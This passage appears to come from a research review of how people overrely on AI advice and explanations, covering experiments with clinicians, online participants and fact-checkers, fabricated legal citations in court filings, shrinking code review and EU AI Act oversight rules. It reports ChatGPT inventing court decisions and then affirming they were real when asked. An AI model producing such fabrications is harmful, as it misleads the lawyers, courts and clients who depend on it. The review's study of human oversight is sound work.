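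The reader's knowledge should matter too. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars overrode wrong advice more often (p = .025). A reader with their own view of a price can notice when an explanation doesn't fit it, while someone who can't solve an exam problem has to judge the explanation by how it looks. But knowledge didn't fully protect participants in the hiring task, who agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning, even though they had the most important piece of information and knew that the AI lacked it.

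The formats may have had different effects because the quality of the writing differed. The written maze directions contained no persuasive argument. Raw reasoning traces are full of doubts and restarts, and readers called almost half of them unhelpful. One-sided justifications are polished even when the answer is wrong, and in the exam experiment they produced the highest overreliance of the five conditions. Palod and colleagues also cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. None of this is a controlled test of writing quality, because the formats also differ in content and length.

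### Flaws that readers can see

An explanation can also reduce trust if it contains an obvious mistake. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested which flaws people notice. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

The researchers took sound reasoning and introduced a single flaw into some of it by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that was not in the picture or description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

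| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed far fewer missing steps than contradictions or made-up details, and the missing steps lowered trust much less. Readers can point to a contradiction or a made-up detail in the text, but they can spot a missing step only if they know what should have been there. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

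Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who missed it gave an average of 3.12, close to the 3.23 from people who saw sound reasoning. An undetected flaw therefore had little effect on trust. People who already trusted the AI may have read less critically, so these ratings don't establish that overlooking the flaw caused the trust.

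Confident wording also made flaws harder to notice. When the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. These rates include people who saw sound reasoning. The wording did not significantly affect agreement or trust.

Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the verdict less without it. It didn't measure overreliance either, because a flawed argument can reach a correct verdict and moral verdicts are open to dispute. The researchers also asked participants directly whether there was an error, which probably made them read more critically than they otherwise would.

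Still, the results suggest why an explanation might increase overreliance in one experiment but not in another. If the explanations of wrong answers contain obvious contradictions, readers can reject some answers they would otherwise have accepted, which offsets the persuasive effect of having an explanation. If the flaws are missing steps, fewer readers will notice them, and more of that effect will remain. Park and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in ordinary reasoning from six AI models that work with images and text, and people checked a sample of its classifications. Missing steps were the most common type of error. Experiments that give every wrong answer a visible flaw, as the maze experiments did, may therefore make explanations seem safer than they are in everyday use.

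## Do professionals check explanations at work?

Most participants in the studies described so far signed up online and did an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Accepting a wrong answer harmed nobody. Doctors, lawyers and programmers know their subject, so some errors are obvious to them, and they have more to lose if they miss one. Overreliance should therefore be less common among them if it comes mainly from ignorance or indifference. But they also have many answers to check and little time for each, so they may still overrely if the cause is habit or the effort of checking.

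Researchers can count how many wrong AI answers clinicians accept in an experiment, but no real patient depends on the result. Records of ordinary work cover decisions with real consequences, but nobody set up a comparison or noted which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps, which coloured the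 parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the AI.

Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate, but the researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The table's figures come from Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan news article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy (about 73% without AI) |
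|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heatmap | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

The heatmaps did not help clinicians recover from the biased advice, even when the heatmaps highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This result is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's theory, because a pneumonia diagnosis based on bone density seems like the kind of obvious error they expected doctors to catch.

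But to see from a heatmap that the AI has diagnosed pneumonia from bone density, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, recognise which part of the body they cover and work out why it is the wrong part. Some may have mistaken a patch of colour over the ribs for a roughly drawn patch over the lung. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Medical training doesn't usually teach people to read the output of an image classifier, so even lung specialists may have little practice at reading heatmaps.

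### Boxes and textbook examples

Another experiment, in 2022, compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters were still in residency. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of them. One group saw a box around the part of the image that supported the AI's diagnosis. The other saw the X-ray next to a typical example of the same disease.

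| AI's advice | Right diagnoses with a box | Right diagnoses with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw the boxes made significantly better diagnoses than those who didn't (adjusted p < .001). When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally badly (adjusted p = .39), but each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

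The physicians' low scores when the advice was wrong don't show how often they relied on the AI too much. Nobody diagnosed the same X-rays without the AI, and some cases were known to be difficult, so many physicians might have been wrong anyway. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

Physicians who saw boxes spent less time considering the advice and were quicker to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as relying on the advice without checking it. It could also mean that the boxes made checking faster by showing physicians where to look. In the convoy experiment by Wright and colleagues, the group that accepted the fewest wrong suggestions was also the quickest when it did accept one.

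The radiologists had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Whether the AI was right affected their ratings of its usefulness more than it affected the other physicians' ratings.

### Do explanations ever help specialists?

In an experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who received explanations with the AI's advice were more accurate than those who received the advice alone. Their balanced accuracy (the average of a person's accuracy on images with a lesion and on images without one) was 83.8%, compared with 79.1% (p = .010).

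Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%. If that is the share of diseased images they identified, the balanced accuracy scores imply that the gain came entirely from healthy images, where accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%. The explanations would then have reduced false alarms but not missed lesions. The results aren't broken down by whether the AI's advice was right, so we can't tell whether the radiologists rejected more of its errors or accepted more of its correct answers.

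Specialists in other fields benefited less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. When they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, they were 88.5% accurate, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the prediction alone.

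If clinicians compared the AI's reasons with their own, their trust should rise when the two matched. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested this on 871 images for which the clinician and the AI had reached the same diagnosis. The correlation between trust and matching reasons was 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust. The clinicians may have seen no need to examine the reasons for a diagnosis they already agreed with.

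Explanations can also reveal one kind of error but not another. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists reviewed an AI that determined how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not the AI's logic for classifying the cancer. They trusted another type most because it resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort to use.

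### Doctors who negotiated with the AI

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied 24 intensive care clinicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors commonly treat it with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) or both. They often disagree about how much of each to give, and nobody can know at the time which choice is best for a particular patient.

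Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real hospital records. They had no AI help with the first. For the second, they saw a written recommendation from an AI trained on past cases. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most influenced how the AI classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw the AI's scores for five possible treatments and how often other clinicians had chosen each one.

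The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a 7-point scale when they saw the measurements that influenced its recommendation than when they saw only the recommendation (p = .018). But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. Each percentage covers 24 decisions, so the difference is about two decisions. Some of the agreement was also coincidence, since for two of the four patients the AI recommended what most of the senior doctors chose without it.

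The average conceals large differences between clinicians.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted some parts and rejected, changed or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed it entirely when unsure, and otherwise overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

A clinician might accept the AI's advice on vasopressors but add fluids, or agree with both treatments but start one a few hours later. The usual measure of overreliance can't record this partial acceptance because it counts each answer as either accepted or rejected.

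The clinicians who negotiated did use the explanations. One planned to give vasopressors but changed to fluids after seeing that few clinicians had given vasopressors to similar patients. This clinician was responding to what other doctors had done, and another participant warned against copying colleagues in this way. A second clinician examined the AI's reasoning and rejected its advice because they couldn't see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would call for fluids and not vasopressors.

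Eleven clinicians said they would settle their doubts by collecting new evidence at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether the patient would respond to fluids. Such a test can be more informative than any explanation because it provides facts the AI didn't have. But it takes time, and the clinicians couldn't do it in the experiment.

The experiment shows that experts can resist an AI's advice, but not that they can tell which advice to resist. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from common practice, and some clinicians dismissed the advice for that reason alone. If the AI had found a better treatment, dismissing it would have been underreliance. Thinking aloud may also have made the clinicians consider the advice more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

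### Where doctors look when the advice is dangerous

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. In each of six cases, the physician examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. Because there was no known right answer to compare the physicians' choices against, the researchers made two of the six recommendations plainly dangerous overdoses or underdoses.

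In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the drugs automatically. The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which recorded usable data for 19 of them. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot.

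| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the AI | 29% | 83% |
| Average fixations on the AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on an explanation | 75 | 94 |

If we count failing to stop the AI as accepting its advice, overreliance was 17%, far lower than in most of the experiments with online participants. It falls to 8% if we also exclude physicians who asked for a senior opinion. Knowledge and realism may both have helped. The design also helped, because the unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians had no time limit, and they had chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's.

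The physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe (p = .002), but almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the chart and monitor to find out what was wrong. They had probably noticed that the AI's dose was far from their own and needed no further reason to reject it. However, they did look at the explanations about 25% more on average, and 19 people were too few to detect a moderate change.

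Opinion was again a poor guide to behaviour. The physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they looked at each one. Eye-tracking can't show whether a person took in a chart, but it can show whether they looked at it. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that decisions alone can't show this, because a doctor who adopts the AI's advice may or may not have gone back to the original image.

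Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which would matter more if the AI were reliable. If only 50 in every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians would, at the same rates, stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. A physician who stops safe advice can still treat the patient well, but the AI then saves little work, and a hospital might pressure its staff to override the AI less.

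Knowledge probably protects people least from mistaken AI advice on hard cases, as with Zhang and colleagues' biographies. The explanations that researchers have tested on clinicians seldom compensate for this.

### Court cases that never existed

Lawyers have relied on AI output without checking it, even when checking seems easy. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injured knee filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, the court ordered the passenger's lawyers to provide copies, and they submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. The federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty.

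Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a decision exists. The lawyers also had a strong reason to check, since they were risking their client's case and their own reputations. But the lawyer who had done the research told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases, and even a one-minute check seems pointless to someone who expects no errors. He did try to check one of the cases, but he did so by asking ChatGPT, which said the case was real.

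Later cases are harder to blame on ignorance, because *Mata* became famous. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into a brief without checking the citations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case for a federal court in California, found errors in about 9 of the 27 citations, including at least two to decisions that did not exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that the brief had half persuaded him until he looked up the decisions. The second firm may have assumed that the first had already checked, since when several people handle the same document, each has a reason to think checking it is someone else's job.

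If a legal database has no record of a decision that an AI cites, the citation is almost certainly wrong. But even if the decision exists, the AI may have misrepresented it, and the only way to find out is to read the judgment. Courts have therefore mostly punished citations of nonexistent decisions, which are the easiest errors to detect. AI could be misdescribing real decisions as often as it invents them, and a busy judge might not notice.

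### More code than people can review

Software companies keep detailed records of how programmers check code. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which colleagues usually review before the change takes effect. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

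The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The next table combines these figures to estimate what happened to every 100 pull requests at the start and to the corresponding 310 later.

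| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were commenting on more pull requests, but the number with no human review had grown ninefold. Each reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, so additional pull requests tended to get a silent approval or no human review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61, so reading one properly probably took longer.

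Review became thinner for all code, not just for code that people knew an AI had written. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to receive human review. The labelled ones also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion.

Much of this was the company's decision. Late in the period, it began sending some pull requests through AI review with automatic approval. Its target also counted completed pull requests, not how carefully they were reviewed, so a reviewer who spent an hour finding a subtle flaw slowed progress toward management's goal of doubling that count. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers skip checks that their employer would want, whereas this company's own target rewarded fewer checks.

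The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Pull requests that undo earlier changes became a slightly smaller share of the total, and developers were not significantly more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But these measures can miss security holes, failures that appear months later and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may have changed less.

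### What records of work leave out

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions about AI-invented material, many of them involving people without a lawyer. These cases show that people skip easy checks, but not how often. A court learns of an invented citation only if it reaches a filing and someone notices it, so the database can't include those that lawyers find and delete from drafts. Nobody knows how many invented citations have gone unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers have filed. If 500 briefs were bad, they would be 0.5% of 100,000 AI-assisted briefs but 0.05% of a million.

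The code review records cover ordinary work as well as failures, but they don't show how carefully anyone read. An approval without comments may follow half an hour of study or none. The records also don't show whether the reviewer read the AI's explanation of its change or whether the change was wrong, and we can't calculate overreliance without knowing which changes were wrong.

### A legal duty to oversee

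The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those for choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

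These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (*The National Law Review*, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Under the Act as adopted, those products include many medical devices. The duties would not cover most of the lawyers and programmers described above, because drafting a brief or writing ordinary software isn't a high-risk use.

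An organisation might be able to meet the duty even when checking takes longer than the job allows, depending on how one reads the article. The article mostly describes what overseers must be able to do. It doesn't require them to check every output, and it sets no minimum time for a check. On a narrow reading, an explanation on the screen, a warning about automation bias and a button to reject the advice might be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had heatmaps and were free to reject the AI's predictions, but biased predictions still made the clinicians less accurate.

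A stricter reading starts from the requirement that oversight be effective. Suppose someone handles 60 job applications in an eight-hour day, or 8 minutes each. If reading each application and recording a decision takes 5 minutes, they have 180 minutes left for checking the AI's recommendations. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, they can check 15 applications. They have the authority to override the AI on the other 45, but little basis for deciding when to do so. It is hard to see how they could correctly interpret all 60 outputs.

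The developer can't solve this problem alone, because the employer sets the workload. The "support" required by Article 26 could reasonably include enough time to check, but the Act doesn't specify this. It also requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which could justify checking only some cases. The general duty requires only that someone be able to check, but the rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two qualified people have separately verified it.

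Festor and colleagues' experiment with physicians suggests that people can oversee an AI without fully checking its explanation, provided they have already formed their own view and the error is large. A recruiter who sees the AI's ranking first and has only three minutes to review it is much less able to do this. Regulators will have to decide whether that recruiter counts as an effective overseer, but not until the oversight duty begins to apply in December 2027.

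## What gets people to check, and what does it cost?

A company could eliminate overreliance by hiding the AI's answers from its staff, but the staff would lose the right answers too. A remedy that makes people accept fewer wrong answers can therefore still do harm if it also makes them reject too many right ones or takes too long. Researchers have tried making people think before they accept an answer, putting evidence next to it, showing arguments for and against it, and making the AI's reasoning easier to inspect.

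### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing step makes someone think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) designed three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*, drawing on research into medical decisions. One made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them ask for it. The researchers suspected that people rarely think through each suggestion and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI.

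*To Trust or to Think* reports an experiment with 199 people in which the forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. It also reports a trade-off between how well people did with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across many kinds of tasks. People who can choose their own software may therefore choose a version that lets more errors through.

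The steps were most helpful to people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy thinking and may use the pause to work on the problem. Others can enter a quick guess and then accept the AI's answer, so the steps may do least for the people least inclined to check.

Forcing steps also take time. Answering first added 14 seconds to each of the timed alien puzzles.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether further steps help people who have already thought about a question. They gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and asked them how many beans were in each of two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. A control group saw the plain advice, and three other groups saw modified versions.

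| Remedy | What it changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Added a warning to verify the advice | Improved appropriate reliance, but only on the LSAT |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Marked the words the model was least sure of | Had the smallest effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less |
| Implicit answer | Gave guidance without stating the answer | Made people better at relying on themselves in both tasks, but took significantly longer |

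The remedies could reduce overreliance, but mostly by making people follow the advice less often, including when it was better than their own answer. We would expect this from a disclaimer, because the same warning appears on right and wrong answers and can't help anyone tell them apart. On the LSAT, the disclaimer may have prompted people to reread the argument and find the mistake themselves, but a photograph of a jar gives them much less to check.

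Highlighting varies from one answer to another, but it shows how probable the model rated each word, not how likely a statement is to be true. A model might split the probability between "roughly" and "about" and then assign a high probability to a false number. A reader who doesn't know this may check the wrong part of the answer.

The jars also show that following wrong advice can be sensible. If a jar holds 403 chickpeas, a person guesses 200 and the AI estimates 300, moving towards the AI's answer improves the person's estimate even though the AI is wrong. Bo and colleagues therefore judged the advice by whether it was better than the person's first guess.

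Participants' confidence generally rose more after they made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after the right one. Someone who has just become surer of a wrong answer is unlikely to go back and check it. The experiment used only four questions, so the differences between the remedies may partly depend on those questions.

### Putting evidence next to the answer

An interface can also make checking easier by showing where a claim comes from. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight two-choice questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources,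 or with both.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Minutes when AI was wrong | Minutes when AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 32.8% | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 1.44 | 1.30 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones, with or without an explanation. When Theta gave no explanation, sources added about 11 seconds to the time people spent on questions it got right and 30 seconds on those it got wrong. The longer time on wrong answers suggests that some people noticed a conflict between the answer and the sources and tried to resolve it.

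Overreliance was high in every condition, partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed. When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. For this reason, the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates.

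Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. In answer to the question about Brazil, for example, Theta said yes but then put the country's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is only about half. Even though these explanations were short paragraphs, people still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with them, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = .002). But the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

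### Did people open the sources?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. The next table combines answers with and without explanations.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 80.5% | 27.3% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| At least one source opened | 63.0% | 18.3% |

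When people opened a source, they made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers and spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes compared with 1.08). They chose whether to open one, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of person who opens sources.

Some participants treated the links themselves as a reason to believe Theta. One wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible." When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, sources raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a 7-point scale. But there is no sign that unopened links increased overreliance. When people left the links closed, they accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than when there were no links, although this comparison also depends on who chose to leave them closed.

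The result might be worse with bad sources. The researchers had checked that the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but they cite other work in which AI search engines often made claims their sources didn't support. An unsupported claim with a link could look just as credible as a supported one to someone who doesn't open the link.

People may skip sources because following a link takes them away from the task. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed this obstacle by putting two documents that people could open with a click on the same page as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants considered eight claims, including one that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, the AI gave a verdict and a percentage for how certain it was. One group saw only the verdict and percentage,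 a second also read a paragraph justifying the verdict, and a third also read a paragraph about what made the AI more or less certain.

This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. People used the documents less when they also had an explanation.

| | Opened every document | Wrong advice used (overreliance) | Right advice not used |
|---|---|---|---|
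| No explanation | 83% | 35.5% | 27.2% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 57% | 39.5% | 23.9% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 55% | 32.1% | 28.6% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's advice (p = .164), so reading fewer documents did not clearly lead to more overreliance. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have needed to open only one document to check whether the AI had read it correctly. One participant reported finding errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation.

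Overreliance was much lower than in the experiment with Theta, but the documents may not be the only reason. Participants could either use the AI's prediction or ask for more research, so they could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. Everyone also had access to the documents, so there was no group without them for comparison. The researchers reported a five-minute limit but not how long people spent on each claim.

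A pre-test by Warren and colleagues suggests another drawback of good evidence. People had to decide whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and they often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question and added the time limit. People who answer from the documents aren't deferring to the AI, but using it doesn't save them much work either.

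The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants also guessed how reliable each document was from its format and language, and most often from whether it contained statistics. Statistics could therefore make a document seem reliable even if nobody checked them. People who trusted the AI more, and who might have needed the documents most, also reported using them less (r = −.29).

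### Reading the passages or reading the summary

Reading evidence takes longer than reading an AI's summary of it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured what people gain from the extra time. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that crowdworkers had written to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. A second read ten Wikipedia passages, averaging 188 words each, and a third read a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages. A fourth read ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and a fifth read both the passages and the explanation.

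ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table separates the claims it got wrong from those it got right.

| What people saw besides the claim | Right overall | Mistakes when ChatGPT was wrong | Mistakes when ChatGPT was right | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 51% | 39% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 46% | 21% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 65% | 13% | 1.01 |
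| Arguments for and against | About 69% | 44% | 27% | – |
| Passages and explanation | About 77% | 57% | 13% | 2.7 |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the published rates. For the two groups that saw the explanation, the columns of mistakes show overreliance and underreliance. The other groups did not see its verdict, so theirs are simply mistakes on the same claims.)

People who read ChatGPT's explanation were about as accurate as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But they made different mistakes, and when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not examine the wrong ones more closely.

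Si and colleagues conclude that reading the passages is still more reliable. That makes sense if missing an AI's error is worse than making some other mistake, as it might be for a fact-checker whose readers also rely on the AI. If all mistakes are equally bad, the explanation did better, because people using it were just as accurate and took less time.

People given the passages as well as the explanation still followed the explanation on 57% of the claims it got wrong, even though they took 2.7 minutes per claim and so were probably reading the passages. The rate was 65% for people given only the explanation, but with 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = .15).

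When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT denied the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader could catch this mistake without knowing anything about Hughes.

### Arguments on both sides

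An AI that argues for only one answer gives readers no reason to consider another. Showing the opposing argument too makes them choose between the two, and this format produced the least overreliance in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. Si and colleagues found that it reduced readers' mistakes on claims ChatGPT got wrong from 65% to 44% (p = .009), but increased their mistakes on claims ChatGPT got right from 13% to 27% (p = .008). Overall accuracy was about 5 points lower.

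Readers most often decided by which argument they found more convincing. This helps only if the AI argues more convincingly for the truth. One false claim was that Joe Torre, who managed the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. When arguing for the claim, ChatGPT wrote that he ranked third, and when arguing against it, that he ranked fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia and read well. Fifth was correct, but a reader would have had to look it up to know.

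In about a quarter of the explanations for their decisions, readers said that both arguments had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it had been told to defend, which revealed the answer. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and a newer model that can argue well for either side might not give readers this clue. From two equally good arguments, readers would learn that the question is open, but not which answer to choose.

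### Making long reasoning easier to inspect

People can settle a factual claim by checking sources, but a mistake in a calculation or logical argument may be in a single step of a very long reasoning trace. In the experiment by Bhambri and colleagues, readers found raw traces demanding. Two recent tools are meant to make traces easier to inspect.

*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to divide a trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it, and stating the answer. Each phase has a summary, and the reader can click through to smaller stages and then the original text. One version of the tool shows the phases as blocks and another shows them as a timeline.

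In their evaluation, 18 people each examined three traces, one as raw text and one in each version of the tool. The researchers scored each person's summaries of the model's strategy from 0 to 2, and the median was 1.5 with either version and 1.0 with raw text. People also found the work less demanding with the blocks (a workload score of 12.5, compared with 20.5 for raw text). They did not finish significantly faster, possibly because clicking through the phases took time.

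Understanding the model's strategy did not help people judge its answer. They judged correctly in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. But the problems were too easy to show a difference. In one, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Most people can work out that it is 72 without reading the model's reasoning, so the experiment hardly tests whether the tool helps them catch wrong answers.

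People gave the same reasoning a median score of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness when it appeared in blocks and 4 when it appeared as raw text. Felder and colleagues present this as a slight improvement, but if a tidier layout also makes faulty reasoning look sounder, the tool could increase overreliance.

A tool called ReasonDiag looks for the errors itself. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first asked nine experienced users what made traces hard to check. Several said the traces were too long and had no summary. Others lost track of which conclusion depended on which assumption when the model revised its reasoning, and some had to search the web to verify individual steps.

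ReasonDiag splits the trace into sentences and discards those that make no claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". A language model identifies which earlier sentences each remaining one depends on. The tool then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises.

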